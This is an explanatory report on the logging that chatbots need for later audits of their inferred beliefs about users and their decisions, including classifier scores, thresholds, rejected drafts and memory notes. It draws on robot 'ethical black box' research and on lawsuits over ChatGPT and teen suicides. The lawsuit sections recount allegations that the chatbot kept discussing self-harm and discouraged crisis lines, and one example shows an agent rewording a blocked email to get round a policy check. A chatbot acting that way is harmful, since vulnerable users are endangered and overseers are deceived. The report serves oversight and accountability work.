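# What conversational agents should log so that their inferred beliefs and decisions can be audited

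## What is there to record when a conversational agent replies?

A conversational agent is a computer program that carries on a dialogue with a person in ordinary language. The best-known ones today are general-purpose chatbots. Each is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time. People ask these chatbots about homework, taxes, quarrels and symptoms. To answer usefully, the system has to guess things that users never said, such as how old they are, what they want and whether they are in danger. Few of those guesses appear on the screen. If a user, a parent, a regulator or a court later asks why the chatbot answered as it did, the explanation will depend largely on what the system recorded at the time.

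In this report, the *transcript* is the messages between the user and the agent, as both saw them. A *log* is any record the system keeps of its own operation, including what the user never sees. An *audit* is a later check that uses records to establish what an agent did, whether it followed its rules and who was responsible. *Auditability* means that a system's records are sufficient for an audit, though what counts as sufficient still has to be worked out. An *inferred belief* is anything the system takes to be true or likely about the user that the user did not state outright. Calling it a belief implies nothing about whether the system has an inner life. A *decision record* is the log entry that states the options considered, the one chosen and the reasons for choosing it.

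In an invented example, somebody types to a general-purpose chatbot at 1:40 a.m., "I don't see the point of any of it any more". Earlier that evening the user asked for help with a covering letter, and some weeks ago the chatbot saved a note that the user was looking for work. The message may mean that job applications are wearing the person out, or it may be a first disclosure of suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot replies within seconds either way.

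### The path of one message

Companies arrange their systems differently and some leave stages out, but usually ordinary software first builds one long input for the language model. It has to do this for every reply because the model carries nothing over from one call to the next. The input opens with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which might cover tone, forbidden subjects and what to do when somebody mentions self-harm. The conversation history follows, whole if it fits and otherwise cut or summarised. A search step then adds the few notes from stored memory that look relevant. In the invented case, the search might find or miss the note about looking for work, and the message reads rather differently with and without it.

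That assembled input exists only during the call. The operator may later rewrite the system prompt, and the user may delete the note. Unless the log contains the assembled input or the exact version of every part, nobody can establish what the model received.

Meanwhile a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model, rates the message for signs of self-harm, for instance, and outputs a number called the classifier score. Suppose the invented message scores 0.41 and the operator has set the threshold for special handling at 0.50. The message gets no special handling, and a moment later the software discards the score, along with any record of which threshold and classifier version applied. A system that logs only the scores above the threshold keeps no evidence of near misses, which are the cases an auditor would most want to see.

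The language model then produces text one fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. Many current models produce reasoning text, also called chain of thought, before the answer that the user sees. For the invented message, this text might include a line such as "probably worn out by job hunting, but check gently". That line would state an inferred belief in plain words, although whether reasoning text can be believed is a hard question. Operators may show this text, summarise it, hide it or delete it. As the computation proceeds, the software discards the probabilities of the fragments it did not pick, along with the model's internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers used to compute those probabilities. Storing all of this for every reply would take far more space than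 storing the conversation.

Partway through a reply, the model may call a tool by outputting a request that other software carries out. Here that could be a web search for crisis lines in the user's country, which already contains a guess about where the user lives. The same search may return other pages next month, so a log that keeps only the query doesn't preserve the results the model received. If the search timed out, the reply lacks a phone number but doesn't show why.

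The model's draft then goes to an output filter, which may be another classifier or a set of rules. The filter passes the draft, blocks it or sends it back for a second attempt. Suppose the first draft recommended a break from job applications, the filter rejected it, and the second draft asked whether the user was safe. The user sees only the second draft. Without a record of the rejected draft and the rule that triggered the rejection, the system appears to have asked about the user's safety on its first attempt.

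The system displays the reply and adds it to the transcript. Sometimes it then saves a note to memory, such as "user feeling discouraged", and a belief inferred from one bad night begins to affect conversations weeks later. The transcript contains only the user's message and the reply.

### Debugging, monitoring and audit

Software companies already log a great deal, mostly to keep their services running. An engineer who is debugging wants every detail of a few failed runs and nothing about the rest. She can turn on detailed logging, send test messages until the fault recurs, and delete the logs once she has fixed it. Live monitoring requires little detail about individual runs. A dashboard shows how many messages the classifier flags or drafts the filter blocks each minute, and someone gets a call when the rate jumps. Those counts are of little use after a few hours.

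An audit starts from one particular conversation, perhaps months old, that nobody thought remarkable at the time. The person asking about it may not work for the company or have any reason to trust it. Logging has to be on by default, because turning it on later can't recover what wasn't recorded.

The invented message didn't crash any program, so there was nothing to debug. The score stayed under the threshold, so the dashboard counted it as an ordinary message. Both kinds of logging worked as intended, but an auditor would still have little beyond the transcript.

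### From the flight recorder to the ethical black box

The idea of a machine that keeps such a record by default comes from aviation. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, applied it to robots in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). They proposed that robots and autonomous systems should continuously record sensor data and relevant internal status, as an aircraft's flight data recorder does. They expected the recordings to help establish why and how a robot had caused an accident, and so who was accountable. In a blog post on the paper, *The case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield (2017) made the stronger claim that nobody could properly investigate robot accidents without such a device.

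Flight recorders, the model for the ethical black box, now store much more than they did at first. According to the short history in Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, they were introduced in 1958 for larger aircraft. Early recorders stored the time, navigation data and the movements of the controls. Later ones added the state of components and the autopilot's settings, and a modern recorder covers more than 1,000 parameters. Lorries and cars have their own versions.

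Aviation also limits how such evidence may be used. Investigators ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again, and they keep this work separate from assigning blame. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), which proposes a framework for investigating robot accidents, notes that information collected in major air accident investigations may be used only for safety, not for legal claims or to punish individuals. The recorder proposed in 2017 was also meant to establish responsibility. An audit as defined above has the same two aims, and people may be less candid with an investigator who is also looking for someone to blame.

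Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, included software such as personal digital assistants among the systems that need governing. They attributed public trust in airliners partly to visible accident investigation. The draft open standard followed in 2022, but it covered only social robots, meaning robots that interact directly with people.

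The draft specifies a recorder with three types of record. One "meta data" record identifies the robot and its manufacturer and must give the name and contact details of a responsible person. One "data data" record lists how many entries the recorder holds and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest are "robot data" records, which store what the robot sensed and did. Each carries its size, the date and time, the robot's own clock reading and a checksum, a short code that shows up accidental corruption. Everything else in a robot data record is optional:

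- the movement that the controller demanded of each motor, and the movement that took place
- readings from touch, infra-red and other sensors, microphone clips and camera stills
- text that the user typed or spoke, and the robot's text reply
- a four-digit decision code, with or without a reason in words
- a free field for whatever the manufacturer wants to add

In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot turns left, and the recorder logs the code 0020 and the words "obstacle detected". The manufacturer or operator decides what each code means. The recorder might log motor data every two seconds and camera stills every ten, but it logs commands and replies as they occur. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues also want the recorder to help with debugging and to let a robot answer a user who asks why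 it just did something. They concede in a footnote that to answer, the robot would have to read its own recorder, which breaks the one-way rule.

When the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Flight recorders work the same way, keeping 17 to 25 hours of data, and some car recorders keep as little as 30 seconds. That suits accidents that people notice immediately, but nobody may notice a harmful reply until long after its record has been overwritten.

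If the invented message were sent to a companion robot that follows the draft and uses the optional fields, the recorder would hold the user's words, the reply, and a decision code, perhaps with a phrase beside it. No field is meant for what the robot believed about the person or for the replies it did not give. A manufacturer could put both in the free field, but two manufacturers would be unlikely to do it the same way, and a standard is meant to show investigators where to look. Winfield (2022), in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, called the draft incomplete because it covers only the data and their format.

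### What the mock investigations found

RoboTIPS, the research project behind the draft, also tested the recorder in staged accidents with volunteers. Its first exercise used no recorder and studied only witnesses. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) describes video interviews with 22 people in November 2020. Each played a retired person who finds a neighbour, Rose, on the floor of her flat next to a care robot. The robot says that it cannot connect to the internet. When asked immediately afterwards what had happened, several participants left out that the robot had spoken or moved closer, even when prompted. They were looking at drawings, at home, and some may not have been concentrating. Still, a log with a text-reply field would have shown what the robot said.

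A pilot with a real robot followed in April 2022. Five Bristol colleagues played the injured resident, a neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and a manager, and only the resident knew the whole plot. Two Oxford colleagues who did not know the plot inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and examined the recorder's data. Winfield reports that they correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident, although the testimony was not always reliable. He withheld the details because the team planned to reuse the plot. The project's news page, RoboTIPS (2025), describes the full run in July 2022, with five volunteers and two expert investigators, who also succeeded. Neither account shows how much the investigators learned from the log and how much from the witnesses.

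The second scenario comes closest to the harms that people fear from chatbots. A young girl grows attached to a robot dog, the attachment becomes addictive, and a software virus changes the dog's behaviour. For ethical reasons, the team simulated only the investigation, in June 2023. The investigators used testimony and logged data to find the cause of the dog's misbehaviour. A log can plausibly help find such a cause, but RoboTIPS does not claim that the recorder captured the girl's distress.

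The fullest account concerns an exoskeleton, a powered frame that supports the wearer's arms. In February 2024, volunteers acted out a day in a warehouse. Paul, who wears the frame, scuffles with his supervisor Mike, and Mike falls. Later Paul goes on lifting boxes alone, against advice, and one drops on his face. The recorder was designed to take twelve readings a second of muscle signals, the resulting decisions to move, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. During the enactment, a fault kept the muscle-sensor data from reaching the recorder.

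*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) reports high confidence about the second accident. All the readings went to zero when Paul fell, which pointed to a complete loss of power, and the organisers had planned to cut the power. No witness had reported a power cut; Paul remembered only that the frame stopped responding. Mike said that Paul had pushed him on purpose during the scuffle, which Paul denied. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which supported Paul's account, but without the muscle data the investigators could not be confident. Even complete muscle data would have shown effort rather than intention.

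The paper calls the zeros unambiguous evidence of power loss, but a page later it says that a broken recorder could also produce a row of zeros, and so recommends a "heartbeat", a regular entry meaning that the robot is switched on and working. The second remark seems sounder. It also applies to chat systems, where a missing classifier score might mean that the classifier failed, that nobody ran it, or that the logging broke.

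The investigators also found the data hard to interpret without an exoskeleton expert on the team. They later thought they should have read the log before the interviews to ask better questions, but they also worried about reading it first, because data logs are persuasive and record only part of what happened.

These exercises are fair evidence that a log adds facts that witnesses miss or forget. They do not test Winfield's stronger claim that a proper investigation is impossible without a log, because none of the published accounts describes a second team working from testimony alone. The project also scripted the accidents itself, and Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation, is a co-author of its 2020 framework.

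### Where a chatbot differs

A decision code is easy to log when the program already contains a decision in readable form. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) describe such a design in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*. A software agent holds an ethical policy, which ranks principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". Other components label each possible action with the principles it would breach, and the agent takes the least unethical action. The options, labels, ranking and result are all data in the program, so a recorder only has to copy them.

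A language model has no such list inside it. It produces its reply to the invented message in fragments, calculating each one from a vast array of numbers, none of which has a label such as "user at risk". Whether the reply asks "are you safe?" or offers tips on covering letters emerges over dozens of these fragments, and the system may never have compared a crisis line with a gentle question. So somebody has to construct the decision record. The model can write one itself, or engineers can add a component that picks among named options before the model writes. The model's own account may be wrong about what produced the reply, and the model may not follow the added component's choice.

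The components around the model are much more like the robot. The memory search, the classifier score and its threshold, the tool call and the filter's result all have readable states that software can record as they occur. For the invented message, such a log could show that the score was 0.41, the threshold was 0.50 and the system therefore gave the message no special handling, but not why the model produced its reply from that input.

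## What does an auditor need besides the transcript?

Classifier scores play a large part in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a wrongful-death case in San Francisco. Adam Raine died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. He had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, since September 2024, at first for schoolwork. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations when they searched his devices after his death, and they sued in August 2025. The account of the scores comes from their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), so it consists of allegations, not findings.

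### Two lawsuits over ChatGPT

The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software rated every message and image for signs of self-harm, and that it flagged 377 messages. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. The other 196 must have scored 50% or less, so a message could be flagged without scoring above 50%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory feature had stored their son's age. The parents say the system never stopped a conversation, although OpenAI could have stopped one, directed him to sources of help or sent his messages to a human reviewer.

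OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its answer to the suit, it relies on the same chat history and counts more than 100 times that ChatGPT directed him to seek help. That count is compatible with the parents' count, because they looked for conversations that the system ended and found none. The parents themselves describe replies that suggested reaching out for help and then carried on with the subject. Anyone with the transcript can check both counts, but can't learn from them what happened to the 377 flags.

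The case was still in its early stages in August 2026. At the end of January a judge had grouped it with similar suits, 13 in all according to *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (Daily Journal, 2026), partly so that they could share discovery, the stage at which each side can require the other to hand over documents. The families would get OpenAI's internal logs through discovery, if OpenAI kept them. In August another judge approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Neither step tested the allegations. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight further suits that state attorneys general announced in October.

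On 11 June 2026 Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI over the death of her daughter Alice. *OpenAI sued by Canadian mother alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide* (Hamit, 2026) reports her claim that ChatGPT at first directed Alice to emergency services but discouraged her from using crisis lines after later updates. The suit also alleges that OpenAI's safety systems neither ended the conversations nor flagged them for human review. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that Alice confided in the chatbot on the night she died. An OpenAI spokesperson said the conversations took place on an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. If so, an outside auditor can't rerun the conversations on that version and has to depend on whatever records the company kept.

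"Flag" may mean different things in the two suits. The Raines' 377 flags are messages that a classifier scored above a threshold. Software can also flag a message for human review by putting it in a queue for somebody to read. If the classifier scored Alice Carrier's messages above the threshold but none reached the queue, her mother and the Raines are complaining of much the same fault, but not if the messages never passed the threshold.

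### Failing to detect and failing to respond

Suppose the invented user again writes "I don't see the point of any of it any more", but this time the chatbot replies only with tips on covering letters. Any of these five histories would produce that transcript.

| What happened inside the system | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| The classifier scored the message 0.08. | The classifier missed it. |
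| The classifier scored it 0.41, and the threshold was 0.50. | Somebody may have set the threshold too high. |
| The classifier scored it 0.93, and no rule used the score. | Nobody had connected the score to a response. |
| The classifier scored it 0.93, the software told the model to offer help, and the model did not. | The model failed to follow the instruction. |
| The classifier timed out, and the reply went out anyway. | The software had no safe fallback. |

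Each fault needs a different fix. Retraining the classifier doesn't help a company that ignored a score of 0.93. Lowering the threshold helps only in the second case, and it causes more false alarms. A company is also more to blame if its software detected the danger and did nothing than if its software missed it.

The Raines claim that OpenAI detected the crisis and failed to respond, and their best support for this is the 23 scores above 90%. Yet they also allege that the last image Adam sent scored 0% for self-harm risk, which would be a failure to detect. In the same exchange, ChatGPT wrote that it knew what he was asking, which the parents take as proof that it recognised his intent. If both allegations are right, the classifier found no risk in the image while the language model wrote that it understood him. An auditor therefore has to check whether each component recognised the risk,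 because there is no single answer for the whole system.

How the parents got the scores also matters. They present them as what OpenAI's own systems recorded in real time, but in that passage they do not explain how they obtained them. They attribute the 0% to OpenAI's Moderation API, a rating service that OpenAI also offers to outside developers, so somebody with the chat history could have run it through the service afterwards. Scores computed later would show what the classifier can detect, but not whether the same version ran that night or whether any other part of ChatGPT received the result. In a neighbouring paragraph the parents switch to the conditional, saying that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed textbook warning signs".

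OpenAI's 100 referrals have a similar gap. The language model may have written them unprompted, because its training favours such replies, or the software may have asked for them in response to a high score. In the first case, the referrals don't show whether the monitoring worked, and they could become less frequent as a conversation grows longer. The Raines quote an August 2025 post in which OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade.

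### Five conditions for a verdict

So an auditor needs the scores, but a list of scores is not yet an audit. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, work backwards from the result that an audit should deliver. They have in mind agents that act through other software, for instance by sending emails, deleting files or making payments. Their verdict on such an agent has five slots:

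V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here *s* is the action under audit, *c* its circumstances, *ν* the finding that it complied with or violated a stated rule, *r* who or what was responsible, and *σ* the guarantee that nobody has altered the evidence. The system must meet one condition for each element.

- Action recoverability, for *s*: the log shows that the action happened, with enough detail to reconstruct it. A log that notes a database query but leaves out the query's text and its results fails this condition.
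- Lifecycle coverage, for *c*: the log includes the phases around the action, such as retries, fallbacks and approvals.
- Policy checkability, for *ν*: the log holds what somebody would need to decide whether the action kept to the rule.
- Responsibility attribution, for *r*: the log allows the auditor to trace the action back from the component that carried it out to whoever set it in motion.
- Evidence integrity, for *σ*: later changes to the log show up. Nian and colleagues grade this in levels, from no protection to signed entries.

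They illustrate lifecycle coverage with an office agent that reads customer records and sends an email. The log shows both steps but omits that a policy check blocked an earlier email, that the agent reworded it, and that a person approved the second version. Without those entries, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from a successful attempt to get around the check. For a chatbot, the equivalent of the blocked email is a draft that the output filter rejects.

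The transcript of the invented conversation fills the first slot well because it contains the reply word for word, but it has little for the others. It omits the rejected draft and the stored notes, and it doesn't show who chose the threshold. Either side could also edit its own copy.

The finding in the third slot also depends on which rule was in force, and the Raines allege that OpenAI changed ChatGPT's rules twice. They claim that ChatGPT had to refuse to engage with self-harm until May 2024, and after that had to give users space to feel heard and not quit the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and asked instead for extra care in risky situations. A reply that kept discussing self-harm would have broken the first rule but followed the second. The auditor therefore needs the rules and their dates, which a record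 of the conversation doesn't include.

To establish who was responsible for a decision, an auditor also needs records of who approved a release or changed an instruction or threshold. The Raines are suing ten OpenAI employees, whom they can't yet name, for allegedly helping to bypass the company's safety testing. A log of messages and scores wouldn't identify those employees, and companies may keep the records that would in a separate place.

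Nian and colleagues attach measures to each condition. Action coverage is the share of relevant steps that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the share of necessary details recorded for each logged step, averaged over those steps. Suppose the invented exchange had five relevant steps: the memory search, the classifier's rating, the web search, the filter's rejection of a draft and the final reply. The log misses the rejection, so coverage is 4/5, or 0.8. For the rating, the auditor needs the score, the threshold, the classifier's version and the time, but the log has only the time, so that entry scores 0.25. The other three entries are complete, so fidelity is (0.25 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4, or about 0.81.

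Those numbers are respectable for a log that contains neither the score nor the rejected draft. The averages give a lost score the same weight as any other lost detail. Nian and colleagues leave each operator to decide what values are good enough and acknowledge that they offer no tested guidance on this. An operator who set the pass mark at 0.8 would accept both numbers.

They acknowledge that their measure of lifecycle coverage, the share of phases that the log reveals, cannot distinguish a phase that never took place from one that left no entry. They suggest logging the start and end of each phase, which is close to the heartbeat that Winfield and his colleagues wanted after their staged exoskeleton accident. A chat system would then log "classifier started" and "classifier finished" for every message, including the harmless ones.

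The framework is more convincing as a checklist than as a tested method. Each of its five conditions can fail while the others hold, so all five are worth keeping. But Nian and colleagues have not proved that five are enough, and they have not yet fully audited a deployed system. Their evidence that current systems fall short is also indirect. They scanned six open-source agent projects with their own tool and got 617 security findings. Security flaws can make a log less trustworthy, but they don't measure auditability, and the scan did not cover commercial chatbots.

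### A rule that nobody can check

The framework's most useful result for chatbots concerns the third slot. A rule is *undecidable* from a log if the auditor cannot conclude from the log either that the agent complied with the rule or that it violated it. The fields a rule requires are the kinds of information needed to apply it. Nian and colleagues show that if one of those fields is missing from every log entry that could bear on the rule, the rule is undecidable.

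The proof is that an auditor can check the rule only if every required field appears somewhere in the relevant entries, so a field missing from all of them makes the check impossible. Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from the definitions. Even if a company logs a million events a day, an auditor cannot check any rule that requires a field missing from all of them.

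To check the rule "when the risk score exceeds 0.9, the next reply must offer help", an auditor needs the score of each message, the order of messages and replies, and whether the reply offered help. The transcript contains the order and the wording of the reply, but not the score.

| Score of the message | Did the next reply offer help? | Finding with the score in the log | Finding without it |
|---|---|---|---|
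| 0.93 | No | Violation | Undecidable |
| 0.41 | No | Compliance, since the rule did not apply | Undecidable |
| 0.93 | Yes | Compliance | Undecidable under the proposition |
| 0.41 | Yes | Compliance | Undecidable under the proposition |

The transcripts in the first two rows are identical, so an auditor needs the score to tell that the first is a violation and the second is not. Compliance in the second row means only that this rule required nothing in that case, not that the reply was good.

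The last two rows show that the proposition is flawed, or at least should not be read so strictly. If the reply offered help, the agent followed the rule whatever the score was, so the auditor can reach a finding without the score. The proposition counts these cases as undecidable because it requires every field on the list every time. For a rule of the form "if this, then that", it would be more accurate to say that the missing score matters only when the agent did not do "that". In practice this helps little, because the auditor still cannot decide the conversations in which the agent offered no help, and those are the ones in which it may have broken the rule.

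The proposition also doesn't cover patchy logs, because it applies only when a field is missing everywhere. If the software stored the score for message 12 but lost it for message 40, the proposition doesn't apply, yet nobody can check the rule for message 40. If an operator logs only scores above 0.9 to save space, an auditor could read a missing score as "0.9 or lower", but only if other entries show that the classifier was running.

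By the Raines' figures, 23 messages scored above 90%, so an auditor applying the rule would read the reply to each of them. The Raines do not claim that OpenAI had such a rule, though. They allege that ChatGPT was instructed to take extra care in risky situations. That instruction specifies no score and no required response, so it is hard to list the log fields that would show whether ChatGPT obeyed it.

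A program can check the score in the invented rule, but whether a reply "offers help" depends on its meaning. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to rules that a program can check, such as "tool X requires prior user approval", which they call structural policies. Rules that depend on meaning remain an open problem for them. The Raine case shows how much readers can disagree about whether a reply offers help. OpenAI counts a reply that directs the user to help, while the parents call some of the crisis resources perfunctory because the conversation simply went on. An operator could avoid part of the argument by having ordinary software display a panel with a crisis line whenever the score passes 0.9. The log can record when the panel appeared, though that wouldn't show whether it was much use to somebody in distress.

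Nian and colleagues also measure the share of an operator's rules for which an auditor can tell from the log whether the agent complied. If the auditor can tell for nine out of ten rules, the share is 0.9. All rules count equally, so a rule about suicide risk has the same weight as a rule about tone.

### Actions only, or reasons as well

Beyond such fields, Nian and colleagues say the log should record the set of policy-relevant actions, "not every latent model state." They list tool calls, requests to outside services, file operations, database queries, approvals and task handoffs to other agents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) want more recorded. Their report, the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, came out of a May 2026 meeting and drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on agents, which names auditability as one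 of ten principles, asks developers to log reasoning traces as well as inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes. These traces include how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

There are good reasons to log only actions. An action, such as sending an email, has a definite beginning and content, so a program can check its log entry against a rule. A program can't check a model's unlabelled activations this way. Reasoning text is readable, but it may not reflect what the answer depended on, and trusting it could leave an auditor worse off than never seeing it. It may also repeat a user's most private disclosures in blunter words. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They cite Google's guidance on secure agents, which warns that logs become targets for attack because they can hold sensitive user input,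 and which recommends logging intermediate reasoning only where feasible.

Logging actions also adds little delay, at least for agents that use tools. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program from their own group that sits between a model's request to use a tool and the tool itself. It checks each request against the operator's rules, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed log entry. In their tests, it blocked all 48 hand-picked attacks and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless requests. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Nobody outside the group helped produce these figures, but even a much longer delay would be tolerable.

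The case for recording reasons is that some questions can't be answered from actions alone. Suppose the invented chatbot replied with tips on covering letters. An action log would include the tips, but not whether the system ever treated the message as a possible sign of danger. Rejecting a question about safety as intrusive is a different failure from never considering one. A developer would correct the two differently, and a court might judge them differently. Rejected plans also matter for near misses. An agent that drafts a harmful reply and then discards it has done nothing wrong in its actions, but its developer would surely want to know about the draft.

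The two positions are closer than they first appear. The blocked email in the example from Nian and colleagues is a rejected plan, and they want it logged because it reached a policy check and so became an event. By the same reasoning, they would log a draft that a chatbot's filter blocked. They differ from Bengio and colleagues over a plan that the model drops before it reaches any other part of the system. In the invented case, that would be a line of reasoning text such as "could ask whether they are safe, but this is probably about work".

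Some of what the Singapore report asks for may not exist. GPT-4o, the model in the Raines' complaint, answered without writing reasoning text first, so a log of its reasoning traces would have been empty, though the software could have logged the stored notes it gave the model. Software can record that the note about looking for work was part of the model's input, but to find out whether the note changed the reply, somebody would have to run the model again without it.

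### When the only action is a reply

Both groups write mainly about agents that change something outside the conversation. Bengio and colleagues distinguish agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act, and Nian and colleagues open with deleted files and payments. The invented chatbot may only read messages and reply to them.

*Auditable Agents* does not include replies to the user in its list of actions, so a conversation without tool calls contains no policy-relevant steps if the list is taken literally. By the framework's convention, action coverage, record fidelity and the score for tracing responsibility all equal 1 when there are no such steps, so a chatbot that logged nothing would get full marks on all three. It could still fail on lifecycle coverage or integrity. Nian and colleagues leave each deployment to define which steps are relevant, so an operator can add replies,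 classifier ratings and filter decisions. But this lets the company under audit choose the steps, and that choice largely determines the outcome of the audit.

Logging only the agent's replies adds very little, because the transcript already contains them. The main difference between an agent that talks and one that moves money is how much an auditor needs to know about the agent's beliefs. A bank can check a payment against a limit and a permission without knowing what the agent believed about the customer, but whether a reply was acceptable often depends on what the agent believed about the user. For example, tips on covering letters are kind to a tired applicant and dreadful to somebody who is thinking of suicide, yet the action log would be the same in both cases.

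The undecidability result suggests a way to choose which inferred beliefs to log, although Nian and colleagues do not use it for this purpose. If a rule depends on what the system believes about the user, the log must include that belief. A rule that applies "when the risk score exceeds 0.9" requires logging the score. The rule "If the user is probably under 18, do not discuss this subject" requires logging the age estimate and the probability that counts as "probably". An operator must store the guesses that its own rules depend on, in a form that an auditor can read, but it need not store every internal state.

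That is enough to check compliance with rules that have a clear condition, and the action-only side is mostly right that the log doesn't need reasoning text for those rules. But it doesn't show why the model wrote what it did or what else it might have written. Reasoning text can at least suggest answers, so Bengio and colleagues have the stronger argument when an investigator already knows what happened and is trying to find the cause.

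Operators can also link more of their guesses to actions that can be logged. The Singapore report's mental-health priorities include monitoring during use to identify people who may be vulnerable, and clear processes inside companies for escalating concerns. If a high score sends a conversation to a human reviewer, the log can record when it arrived, who opened it and what the reviewer decided. If such entries had existed for Adam Raine's 23 highest-scoring messages, the two sides would have less to argue about. A company that never sends anything to a reviewer has no such entries, and its log may look the same as that of a company whose classifier found nothing.

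## How can an agent's beliefs about a user be written down?

*Conv-BDI* (Walker, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a framework for describing conversational agents, uses the example of a telephone assistant at a clinic. The assistant's beliefs include that Patient 103 has test results waiting, that the results show a serious condition, and that the patient "has shown emotional sensitivity in prior interactions". The first two could come from the clinic's files. The third is an inference from earlier calls, and an auditor can do very little with it as it stands. It doesn't record which calls it was based on, how long ago they took place, whether a nurse typed it or a model generated it, or with how much confidence.

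Walker and colleagues use the word "belief" broadly. They include the dialogue so far, any documents the system retrieves, and even the numbers inside a language model, since those encode what the model has learned about the world. Nobody can read a statement about one particular user off those numbers, so an operator who wants to log an inferred belief has to get it into a readable form first. It can be a belief state, which is an explicit list of possibilities with a probability for each. It can be a score or label from a separate classifier, or a sentence in the agent's long-term memory. For the invented user who writes "I don't see the point of any of it any more", the entries might look like this:

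| Field | Belief state | Classifier score | Memory entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Acute risk, low mood or figure of speech | Self-harm | "User is looking for work" |
| Confidence | 0.10, 0.52, 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Evidence | Tonight's message; average rates for users with no history | Tonight's message alone | Two messages from 12 March |
| Time | 1:40 a.m. | 1:40 a.m. | 12 March, 9:15 p.m. |
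| Made by | Belief module, version 3 | Classifier, version 7, threshold 0.50 | Summarising model, version 2 |
| Expires | At the next message | At the next message | After 90 days unless confirmed |

Expiry here means the time after which the agent should stop acting on the belief, not the time when the company deletes the record.

### A list of possibilities with probabilities

The belief state in the table comes from Bayes' rule, which needs two numbers for each reading of the message. The prior is the probability the system gave to that reading before the message arrived. The likelihood is the probability that a person in that state would write such a message. The rule multiplies the two and then divides by the total over all readings, so that the results, called posteriors, add up to 1:

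posterior = (prior × likelihood) / (sum of prior × likelihood over all readings)

Suppose the likelihoods are 0.5 for acute risk, 0.3 for low mood and 0.05 for a figure of speech. For a user with no history, the priors might be 0.02, 0.18 and 0.80. The products are 0.010, 0.054 and 0.040, which add up to 0.104, so the posterior probability of acute risk is 0.010 / 0.104, or about 0.10. Now suppose the agent's memory held an earlier disclosure of suicidal thoughts, which raised the prior for acute risk to 0.30.

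| Reading | Likelihood | Prior, no history | Posterior | Prior, earlier disclosure | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute risk | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Low mood | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Figure of speech | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

In both cases, the message multiplies the odds of acute risk against a figure of speech by ten, from 1:40 to 1:4 for the user with no history and from 1:1 to 10:1 for the other. The difference between 0.10 and 0.53 therefore comes entirely from the prior.

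An auditor who found only "acute risk 0.53" in the log might well conclude that the system had found the message alarming. If the log also held the likelihoods, she could divide each posterior by its likelihood and rescale to recover the priors of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. But she still couldn't tell why the prior for acute risk was 0.30. It could come from something the user disclosed, a line about the user's sister that a summarising model misread, or a default that the company raised for all users after bad press. If the note about the sister is to blame, removing it lowers acute risk from 0.53 to 0.10. The log entry therefore has to identify the evidence that set the prior, including the specific memory note and its version.

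A belief state also leaves out possibilities its designers didn't think of, such as the user quoting a song or asking on behalf of a friend. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a missing possibility's share is spread over the listed ones, and a reader can't tell this from the numbers. An "other" category helps a bit. The listed readings can also overlap, since people in a low mood use figures of speech too.

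### A negotiator that writes down what it believes

The likelihoods are the weak point of the example, because nobody has measured how often people at acute risk type that sentence. In practice a model would have to supply them. Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, tried this on a problem with a known answer, using CaSiNo, a collection of 1,030 written negotiations in which two people divide up camping supplies. Each person has a private ranking of food, water and firewood, and earns 5 points per package of their first choice, 4 for their second and 3 for their third. There are therefore six possible rankings for the other side.

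Their first system, the teacher, works in separate steps. A language model with 8 billion parameters reads the dialogue so far and scores how well it fits each of the six rankings. Ordinary code turns those scores into a belief state, starting from equal probabilities. For every possible division of the supplies, a planner then adds the agent's own points to the other side's expected points, and it uses the totals to decide whether to accept or make another offer. Cui and Lin then trained a second model of the same size, the student, to imitate the teacher's output. The student writes a belief state, an action, the terms of any offer and a message to the other side in a single output, with each in its own labelled field.

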